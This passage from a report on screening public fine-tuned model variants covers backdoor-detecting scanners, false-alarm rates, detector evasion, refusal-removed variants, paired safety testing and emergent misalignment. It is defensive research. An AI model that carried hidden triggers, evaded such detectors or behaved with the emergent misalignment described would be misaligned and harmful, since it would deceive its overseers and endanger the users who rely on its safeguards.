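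The audit also shows that a simple file check can catch a problem that testing a model's replies misses. Adding an adapter made for Llama 3 to a merge based on Llama 3.1 reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 61.5% to 38.1%. Comparing the model's replies to ten short prompts with and without the adapter had revealed nothing unusual, but reading the parent's name in the configuration file was enough to catch the mismatch.

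All these detectors need the adapter as a separate file. If the uploader has merged it into the parent model, a host must first identify the parent, download both models and subtract one from the other. For a model with seven billion parameters, the host must handle about 30 gigabytes instead of a few megabytes. The studies did not test their detectors on changes recovered by subtraction.

### LoRAScan, which runs the model

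In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead assume that someone wants to use an untrusted adapter, and they try to block prompts that contain a trigger.

The method relies on the adapter's matrix A, which compresses each input before matrix B expands it. Obidov and colleagues observed that a trigger tends to produce a sharp spike in A's output at a few words of the prompt. Before using an adapter, they run 40 ordinary prompts through it and find the 5% of places in the network where A's output varies least. They then monitor only those places, where a spike stands out most. This blocked 98.49% of the prompts that contained triggers, compared with 81% when they monitored every place.

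That figure comes from 75 backdoored adapters for five models. LoRAScan let through 96.59% of the clean prompts, so a service that received 10,000 clean prompts a day would refuse about 340 of them. Preparation took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each prompt took another 30 milliseconds, on a server with two high-end graphics processors.

At that speed a hub could prepare 5,000 adapters in about 17 hours, but it would learn very little, because LoRAScan reacts only when a trigger arrives and the hub does not know what trigger to send. (Finding unknown behaviour by comparing a variant with its parent is a separate problem.) LoRAScan is more useful to a company that runs other people's adapters, which can use it to protect users without deciding whether an adapter is malicious.

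### How many alarms would be false

Harmful uploads are rare, so a detector that looks accurate can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a hub screens 5,000 uploads and updates a day, and 0.1% of them are harmful. That makes five harmful files and 4,995 harmless ones. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce

5 × 0.95 ≈ 5 true alarms

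4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 12 is correct. More generally, if p is the share of harmful files, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The result depends far more on p and f than on d. Raising the detection rate d from 95% to 100% adds one more true alarm every four days, while cutting the false-alarm rate f to 0.1% removes 45 false alarms a day.

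| Share harmful | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 47.5 | 49.5 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.8 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8 | 5 | 49% |
| 0.013% | 1% | 0.6 | 50 | 1% |

The last row uses the rate of malicious templates that *Canary* found. It is the only row based on a measurement, and it shows the worst result. A first pass over all 3.27 million repositories with a 1% false-alarm rate would also produce a backlog of nearly 33,000 false alarms.

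A host can't tell from AUROC where it would fall in this table, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. The host needs to know the false-alarm rate at the threshold it will use. To be reasonably confident that this rate is below 0.1%, it would have to test about 3,000 harmless adapters and get no false alarms. Africa and colleagues tested 627 unrelated adapters, which is only enough to rule out rates above roughly 0.5%, and only for subjects as far from human faces as birds and textures.

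Requiring two different detectors to agree would help a lot. If both had the rates in the example and their errors were independent, together they would raise one false alarm every two days and still catch about 90% of the harmful files. Their errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, since an unusual but harmless adapter may well trigger both. But Africa and colleagues found that their weight-based classifier and an older method, which runs the image generator from random noise, made partly different errors. Combining them raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995 over the seven categories, but required running every adapter.

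### Review and evasion

With so many false alarms, a host cannot safely delete everything a detector flags. Reviewing the example's 55 daily alarms at half an hour each would take about 27 staff hours a day, which a large hub could staff. *Canary* describes its findings as "review prompts, not verdicts", and hosts should treat a score calculated from weights the same way.

Reviewers can usually tell what a suspicious script or template does by reading it, but a high score from 20 statistics takes much longer to investigate. They would have to test the adapter without knowing its trigger, or look for other evidence, such as what else the account has uploaded. If they suspect child abuse material, they can't generate an image to check, so a false accusation, which would be very serious, would also be hard to disprove. Africa and colleagues suggest using the weight-based score as one layer of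 moderation, alongside reviewing metadata and comparing images with databases of known abuse material.

An uploader who knows how a detector works can try to evade it. Publishing the detector makes this easier, because an attacker can test a file privately and upload it only once it passes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that spreading a backdoor more thinly through an adapter would make it harder to detect and less reliable, but they did not test this. The age classifier was robust to rescaling, lower precision and random noise, but Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective evasion methods, and withheld the details.

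A host can keep some of its detectors private and change them from time to time, though outsiders then can't check how often the detectors are wrong. Simple checks are worth keeping even where they are easy to evade, because attackers don't always try. The fake Qwen2 model, for example, was a file of only 10 kilobytes.

These detectors look for malware, triggers and the subjects of images, and many risky variants contain nothing of the kind. The medical fine-tune that often gave unsafe answers would have passed all of them, because its maker had presumably hidden nothing. Most variants with refusals removed would pass too, and many of those are openly labeled as such.

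## Choosing which variants to test within a budget

Testers have to run variants to catch the ones that file checks miss, but nobody can run every test on every variant. Casper and colleagues include "How can we scalably evaluate thousands of models?" among the field's open problems. The models have many different architectures, new ones arrive constantly, and evaluators lack the infrastructure to test them at scale. Evaluators can't keep up even with the far smaller number of frontier models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

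Getting the models to run at all is a serious obstacle. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) selected 400 fine-tunes from each of four popular families, but only 1,208 of the 1,600 would download and run. Some of the rest had missing weights, and others were too old for current software.

Which variants to test depends on what the tester wants to know. A random sample shows how common a fault is among variants, while a sample weighted by downloads shows how much use it affects. Finding the few worst variants requires concentrating on suspicious ones, since neither kind of sample is much good for that.

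### Estimating how common a fault is

In a random sample, every variant on the list has the same chance of selection. If 15 of 300 fail a test, the best estimate is that 5% of the family would fail, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

If none of them fails, the true rate could still be above zero. When a share p of the family is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen variants all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

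(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean results, p could be as high as 1%, or 1,000 faulty variants in a family of 100,000. Lowering that upper bound to 100 faulty variants would take 3,000 clean results.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for drug trials in which nobody suffered a side effect. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on checking whether a parasitic disease has gone from a region, gives a formula that takes the quality of the test into account:

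expected positives = N[a + (b − a)p]

Here N is the sample size, a is the false-alarm rate and b is the detection rate. If a = 1%, about three of every 300 harmless variants will fail the test, so three failures in 300 might mean that nothing is wrong. If there are no false alarms but the test detects only 80% of faulty variants, 300 clean results are consistent with a fault rate of up to 1.25% instead of 1%. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, b is close to zero, so no sample is large enough to rule it out.

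The estimate also covers only the variants that run. If a quarter of the variants won't load, they may well differ from the rest, and someone with older software may still be using them.

Researchers often choose variants in other ways, for good reasons, but their results then can't show how common a fault is. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, ranked them by how well their makers had documented them, and picked a diverse set by hand. They ended up with 14 models, including the originals, and a test set of 12,538 prompts. Running every prompt on every model takes about 175,500 queries, enough to ask 585 variants 300 questions each. Testing more variants with fewer questions would have revealed less about each model but much more about the families.

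### Covering most of the use

To weight a sample by use, a tester gives each variant a chance of selection proportional to its downloads. If 5% of the draws pick a faulty variant, about 5% of downloads go to faulty variants. A small share of repositories receives nearly all downloads, so testing all of the most popular variants is often simpler. Kahana and colleagues found that two official releases received over 80% of downloads in the Qwen2.5-3B family.

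This is an efficient way to protect ordinary users, but it can miss the most capable variants. Kahana and colleagues tested over 2,000 models and found obscure variants in every family that outperformed the popular ones. On school mathematics, the best Llama-3.1-8B variant scored 96.0% and the best popular version scored 83.2%. In the Mistral-7B family, the scores were 80.7% and 40.6%. These stronger variants usually did not cluster in a predictable part of the family tree, and the documentation for 22 of the 24 top performers gave no relevant test results.

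There is little reason to expect popularity to predict dangerous skills any better than it predicts mathematical skill. Kahana and colleagues also drew most of their candidates from the 300 most popular fine-tunes or adapters in each family and only 100 at random, so the untested models probably include even stronger ones.

### Searching for the worst variants

Testers can use a risk score to choose variants before anyone runs a model. One option is the measure from Dombrowski and colleagues, E = A × C, where A is the parent model's accuracy on dangerous knowledge and C is the variant's compliance rate, with a guess in place of the measured C. Suppose a tester guesses 0.9 for any variant labelled "uncensored" and 0.1 for an unlabelled one. If a large parent has an A of 0.85, the labelled variant scores 0.77 and the unlabelled one 0.09. If a small parent has an A of 0.55, the labelled variant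 scores 0.50. The tester can then adjust the guess using the training data, the uploader's record and any flags from screening.

Each of these clues has weaknesses. Labels can be very misleading. On Han and Takahashi's safety benchmarks, an "abliterated" variant of Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.9 points below Meta's chat version, while a fine-tune called Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose name doesn't suggest weakened safety, scored 14.2 points below it. Few uploaders list their training data. An uploader's record helps with prolific accounts, but many accounts have no record. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 69% to 75% of the people who removed refusals by fine-tuning made only one such model. Among users of the leading automated tool, which accounted for 54% of new refusal-removed models in early 2026, the share was 48.7%.

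The tester can check the score by also testing a random sample of variants. If low-scoring variants in the sample keep turning out to be faulty, the score leaves out something that predicts faults.

Early results can determine which models to test further. Kahana and colleagues adapted a method called sequential halving, which repeatedly tests all the remaining candidates and discards the weakest. In their version, with a budget that averages 50 questions per model, every model first gets the same 30 questions and the best 100 advance. Those models then get 75 questions each, and the models left in later rounds get 150, 300 and 600. In families of 280 to 650 models, the chosen models had average ranks of 1.6 to 3.6, compared with 17 to 115 when every model got 50 questions.

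A tester running the same search on harmful requests would do better to look for every variant that complies more often than a set threshold than for a single winner, since hundreds of refusal-removed variants may comply with nearly everything. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), which covers choosing models for AI agents, includes a related method for this kind of search. The rule of three gives a rough idea of when to drop a candidate. A variant that refuses all of 30 randomly chosen harmful requests probably complies with fewer than 10% of such requests, so a tester with a threshold of 20% could drop it. This estimate applies only to the kind of request tested, and a variant dropped for refusing weapons questions might still give dangerous medical advice.

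### Predicting scores from a variant's relatives

Testers could save more effort if they could predict an untested variant's score from its parent's. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tried this with 2,934 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Its six benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, with about 21,000 questions in total.

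Their simplest method, lineage averaging, predicts that a variant will answer each question as its parent did, or takes the average if it has several close relatives. The more elaborate method gives each model u a short list of numbers m and each question i another list x, and calculates the probability of a correct answer as

σ(m · x)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the lists to fit the known results, with a penalty proportional to

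½ Σ Aᵤᵥ ‖mᵤ − mᵥ‖²

Aᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the models u and v came directly from the other, and 0 otherwise. The penalty makes related models' lists more similar, so the list for a variant with few results of its own ends up close to its parent's. A second penalty does the same for questions with similar wording.

For comparison, the researchers also tested a neural network that used each model's architecture, type and size, but not the models it was derived from. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is perfect.

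| Method | Qwen2.5-7B family | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Lineage averaging | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Lineage clearly helps, but these predictions are too rough to replace testing. A correlation of 0.719 accounts for only about half of the variation between models. Because it comes from just 18 test models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even a high correlation would show only that the method ranks models well, and the predicted scores could still all be too high.

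Within the Qwen family, lineage averaging predicted performance fairly well on a test of difficult reasoning (0.612) but badly on instruction-following (0.175). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes instruction-following much more than specialised knowledge. Refusal is probably more like instruction-following in this respect, which would make lineage least useful for predicting whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

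*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It concludes from over 7.1 million responses by 21 open-weight models that refusal and compliance are stable within families. But this conclusion rests mainly on comparisons between successive official releases of Llama and Qwen, whose developers presumably repeated much of their safety training, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. Two of the paper's results show how badly descent can predict safety. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter R1 model, a fine-tune of a Qwen2.5 model, gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic prompts on one benchmark, compared with 0.16% for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-7B.

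Han and Takahashi found that variants of a single model differed widely in safety. The fine-tunes ranged from 14.2 points less safe to 6.2 points safer than Meta's chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. A prediction based on lineage alone would have put all these differences near zero. The method of Tamura and colleagues has this weakness because it treats every parent–child link alike. It pulls a model towards its parent just as strongly when the maker deliberately removed the refusals as when the change was harmless.

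Testing a new model on a few benchmarks can greatly improve predictions of its other scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only results from older models and a few from each new model. The typical prediction was off by 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. Their method also estimates how reliable each prediction is, so a tester could run only the benchmarks with uncertain predictions. However, they studied capability scores of well-known models and excluded near-duplicate versions, so the method would need new data before anyone relied on it to predict refusals in obscure fine-tunes.

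Predicted test results are more useful for choosing which variants to test than for declaring a variant safe. If a variant's result on a short test is far from the prediction, a longer test is worthwhile.

### What the tests cost

A short refusal test can cost less than a dollar per variant, not counting staff time. Suppose a tester asks a variant with eight billion parameters 300 questions, and downloading the model, loading it and generating the answers take 15 minutes on one graphics processor. That costs 63 cents at $2.50 an hour, the rate in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Having another model grade the answers would add less than ten cents at the prices in *SecProbe* (2026), a cybersecurity test for AI agents.

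Testing a variant as an agent, which uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, costs hundreds of times as much. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test with about 1,000 tasks per model, reports costs of $50 to $500, but its prices and token counts imply a range of about $25 to $1,050. SecProbe's budget was about $5,000 for testing nine models on 353 tasks with two sets of agent software, or roughly 79 cents per attempt.

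Measuring the most a model can do costs even more. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt when models could use up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million, so a cheaper test would have understated what they could do. At $10 per attempt, an evaluation with 100 tasks and five attempts at each would cost about $5,000. Studies of whether AI helps people do real laboratory work cost millions, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, and researchers can't repeat them even for every major release.

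The next table multiplies these figures by the number of models, assuming $1 for a refusal test, $200 for an agent safety test and $5,000 for a full cyber evaluation.

| Test | 10,000 variants | 2.96 million models |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal test | $10,000 | $3 million |
| Agent safety test | $2 million | $590 million |
| Full cyber evaluation | $50 million | $15 billion |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the hub includes image and speech models that need other tests, and larger language models cost more to run. A large hub could probably still afford to give every language model a short refusal test, and testing 2,500 new models a day would cost around $2,500 a day. Running the agent tests on every model would not be realistic. The full evaluation would be too expensive to run on every model even at a tenth of the price. That lower price may be more accurate for small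 variants, since AISI's figure comes from frontier models.

Better methods will only partly narrow this gap. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping model rankings nearly the same, but have cut the cost of agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Shortened benchmarks may also leave out the few questions that would expose an unusual fault.

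*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At the slowest of those rates, a $5,000 test would cost about $560 a year later. But testers have reason to raise the compute limit as prices fall, because AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that higher limits change the measured capability.

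### A programme for 10,000 variants

Suppose a tester is responsible for 10,000 public variants of an eight-billion-parameter parent model, with the costs assumed above. The tester also assumes that the 200 most downloaded variants account for most of the use, that 500 others look suspicious, and that 200 variants will need a second test during the year. The suspicious group includes variants with high risk scores, screening flags or poor results on the short test.

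| Variants tested | Number | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | Short refusal test | $10,000 |
| Most downloaded | 200 | Agent safety test | $40,000 |
| Flagged as suspicious | 500 | Agent safety test | $100,000 |
| Random sample of the other 9,300 | 300 | Agent safety test | $60,000 |
| Retests | 200 | Agent safety test | $40,000 |
| Apparently most capable | 20 | Full cyber evaluation | $100,000 |
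| Total | | | $350,000 |

Retests cover variants whose files have changed, those that are newly popular and those with borderline results. A single run of an agent test can be misleading. Hugging Face cites a case in which agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every agent safety test in the table eight times would raise their cost from $240,000 to $1.92 million, so the tester would have to repeat only the tests whose results matter most.

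The tester should not pool the results from the three groups, because that would overstate the failure rate. Suppose 10 of the popular variants fail the agent test, along with 200 of the suspicious ones and 6 of the random sample. That is 216 failures in 1,000 variants, or nearly 22%, but the tester picked half of these variants because they looked bad. In the random sample, 2% failed, which implies about 186 failures among the 9,300 variants that are neither popular nor suspicious. The estimate for the whole family is 10 + 200 + 186 = 396, or about 4%. Because the 186 is based on only six failures, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 400.

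The tester would have identified only six of those 186 variants. Even if the random sample had produced no failures, up to 93 of the 9,300 variants could still be faulty. A single exceptionally dangerous variant that passed the refusal test and raised no flags would have about a 3% chance of being in the sample. The programme would also miss hidden triggers, kinds of harm that the tests don't cover, and any variant not in the inventory.

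The results for a popular family would also soon be out of date. At 200 new derivatives a day, roughly Qwen's rate in 2026, the family would double in 50 days. Short tests of the new derivatives would cost only $200 a day, but by then the random sample would describe only half of the family.

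## Measuring how a variant differs from its parent

A variant's score is hard to interpret without its parent's. If a medical fine-tune carries out 15% of harmful requests, fine-tuning may have weakened the safeguards, or the parent may comply just as often. Testers can find out by running both models on the same prompts.

### The paired test

The tester runs both models with the same system prompt, numerical precision, limit on answer length and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). Both models answer three sets of prompts:

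- harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse
- harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process
- capability tasks with known answers

A judge, usually another language model, then labels the answers without any indication of which model wrote them.

Testers can easily mistake a difference in settings for a difference in weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off and then on. The weights stayed the same, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the one with eight billion. A tester who ran the variant with thinking mode on and its parent with thinking mode off might blame the fine-tuning for a rise like this.

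The comparison also has to use the right parent. Latif and colleagues audited twelve seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, which its developer had published from different stages and branches of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after the first stage of instruction training, then ended at 3.9% in the final Instruct version and 7.6% in the final Think version. A variant with a rate of 7% would be much safer than the pretrained model and about as safe as Think, but it would give unsafe answers nearly twice as often as Instruct. Whether its maker weakened the safeguards depends on which of these models the maker started from, and a model card that lists the parent only as "OLMo 3" would not identify it.

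Because both models answer the same prompts, the tester can concentrate on the prompts where they differ. Let n be the number of harmful requests, b the number that only the variant carried out, and c the number that only the parent carried out. The change in compliance rate is

D = (b − c) / n

and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a tester gives a variant and its parent the same 300 requests. Both models carry out 25 of them, the variant alone carries out 20, and the parent alone carries out 5. The compliance rate is therefore 10% for the parent and 15% for the variant. The standard error of this 5-point rise is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 8.2 points. If the tester had given each model a different set of 300 requests and found the same two rates, the interval would have run from just below zero to about 10 points, which is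 compatible with no change.

A related calculation, McNemar's exact test, gives the probability that 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5, which is about 0.4%. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, the same test gave 5.35%, so the small rise in thinking mode could well have been chance. The rises at the three smaller sizes were statistically significant.

### Reading refusals together with capability

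A variant that complies with fewer harmful requests than its parent may simply refuse more requests of every kind. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%.

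The same thing happens among fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi tested one, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, that scored 18.5 points higher than its parent on refusing harmful requests but 29.7 points lower on accepting harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a large improvement in safety.

Capability results help in interpreting safety scores because a broken model can look dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on harmless datasets. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. After training on it, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, labelled many of these meaningless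 replies unsafe. The model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and that of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of the increase probably occurred because the models had become less able to write answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, alongside every safety score.

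A broken model can also look safe if its missing answers are counted as safe. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model in the audit by Latif and colleagues, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning has not refused the request.

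The three sets of results are therefore easiest to interpret side by side:

| Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused | Capability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Same or fewer | Same | Weaker safeguards, skills intact |
| More | Same or fewer | Higher | Weaker safeguards and greater skill |
| Fewer | More | Same | Refuses more of everything |
| Fewer | Same | Much lower | Often fails to produce a usable answer |

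The second row should worry a tester most.

### What tests of public variants have found

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models from the census of 8,608, with five unmodified models as controls. Each received 50 prompts, drafted by DeepSeek R1 and edited by Sokhansanj, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulations. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the controls.

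The 61-point gap is about five times the standard deviation within either group, so it isn't due to the choice of prompts or models. Compliance with harmful instructions, such as requests for phishing scripts, rose especially sharply, from almost zero to over 75%. But some prompts concerned Chinese rules on political content, and many people outside China would not consider it harmful to answer them.

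A script had picked the 20 models by looking for signs of modification, favouring large, recent models from each family. The result shows that prominent models of this kind mostly behave as labelled. It is not an estimate for the whole census, and it doesn't show how much modification changed any particular model, because the controls were not the parents of the 20. One control, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, raised the control average considerably. It complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. It is a fine-tune of a Qwen model, so it is not strictly "unmodified".

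The test's 50 prompts are also too few to rank the models, because a compliance rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

Han and Takahashi compared fine-tunes with their parents. They measured four things on a scale from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average change from the official chat version. For all four, a negative number means the variants did worse.

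| Parent | Variants | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The first row overstates the loss of safety because one of its eight "variants" is Meta's own pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which never had the chat version's safety training. Excluding that model reduces the average loss on harmful requests from 4.9 to 3.1 points, and the loss on cyberattacks from 4.8 to 0.6.

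Only knowledge and reasoning got worse in all four families. The measure is weak for the smallest models, since even Meta's chat version of Llama-3.2-1B scored just 16.9, but the larger models showed the same decline. Safety changed in different directions across families, and the researchers had chosen well-documented models by hand, so none of these averages would reliably predict the results for an untested variant.

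### How the judge, the prompts and chance affect the score

Sokhansanj compared five candidate judge models with human labels on 300 responses. When judging only whether a response complied, Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the human labels 68.3% of the time, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 89.0%, gpt-oss-120b 94.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 97.3% and GPT-5 99.7%. The published results use GPT-5 as the judge. Sokhansanj wrote the definition of compliance and assigned all the human labels, so the GPT-5 figure shows that the model applied the definition as Sokhansanj would, but not that its judgments were correct.

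A poor judge can hide most of a real difference. Suppose a judge gets a share e of the answers wrong, equally often in both directions. A true compliance rate p then appears as

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

and the gap between two models shrinks to 1 − 2e of its true size. If GPT-5's rates are correct and Llama-3.3-70B makes errors of this kind, e is 0.317. The modified models would appear to comply with 61% of the prompts instead of 80%, and the controls with 39% instead of 19%. The gap would fall from 61 points to 22. In practice a judge may make more errors on one model's style of answer than on the other's, and this could also create a difference where none exists.

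A judge that did badly in one study may do well in another. Al Hasan and Biswas used the same Llama-3.3-70B as their main judge, and one of them checked 50 of its labels and found 47 correct. They gave it different prompts to judge and different definitions to apply. Testers therefore need to check a judge against human labels from their own test.

Some behaviors are much easier to judge than others. When Al Hasan and Biswas added a Qwen model as a second judge, the correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that gave indirect or partial help, often with a warning attached.

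Han and Takahashi had three judges vote on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. The researchers were testing a patch meant to restore refusals. For some groups of models, using a single judge's labels could reverse the conclusion about whether the patch had made the models safer. Han and Takahashi rely on the majority vote and treat the size of each difference as a rough guide.

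The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it gave fewer harmful answers than its parent on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more on those in BeaverTails-Intent. Wording matters even within one set. In Latif and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-1.5B carried out 13.1% of harmful requests as originally written and 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 styles. A parent and a variant may therefore look equally safe on a test that contains only blunt requests, even if only the parent would refuse politer versions.

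Chance affects both the training and the test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which determine, for example, the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment on Llama, this produced 150 models, all of which they tested on SORRY-Bench.

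Two Llama models were fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset for four passes, with only the random seed differing. One then carried out 73% of the unsafe requests and the other 82%, although sampling may have added to the gap. The Llama models scored higher on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Repeated tests of the same model at 0.7 also gave different scores, and these generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their parents.

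Variation between training seeds matters less to a tester monitoring variants than to a researcher studying a training method, because people will run the one set of weights that the maker published. But the tester can't assume that another variant made by the same recipe will get the same score. Variation from sampling affects every test at a temperature above zero, and the tester can measure it by running the prompts several times.

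### Safeguards lost by accident

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it has no harmful intent. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, according to a review by Fraser and colleagues. Other researchers found the same after training on school mathematics, and one group concluded that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safeguards the most.

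This may be partly because safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model usually continues the way it starts, refusing after "I can't help with that" and answering after "Here are five ways." Fine-tuning on thousands of examples that all begin by answering could change how the model starts its replies without teaching it anything harmful.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training process itself made the models more harmful. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own, then trained Llama on those in the same way. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on human answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before training. The increase in harmfulness therefore seems to come mainly from something new in the content or style of the original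 answers.

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe, but it sometimes makes it safer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8% and its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Across their models, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw it rise or stay level. The studies used different judges, and the only model they shared, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful in both. A maker's claim that the training data were harmless is probably true, but it cannot replace a safety test.

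Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves far outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A refusal test may miss it because the bad answers can come in reply to innocent questions.

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is real but less general than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, with cases concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion parameters. If size matters this much, the typical public variant, at around eight billion parameters, is at fairly low risk. Stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the model's performance on the task.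 *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Models had seemed to recover quickly when retrained on good examples, but this apparent recovery largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

Testing for emergent misalignment requires a wide range of questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions revealed much more misalignment than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, so it scores eight kinds of behaviour separately. It also compares each model with a control fine-tuned on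 harmless data, which separates the effect of bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Someone testing another developer's variant would have to train such a control, often without knowing how the variant was fine-tuned.

A good test result after a repair doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which three mitigations that developers use in practice reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The remaining misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, some of them harmless.

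### Looking for changes that no test anticipates

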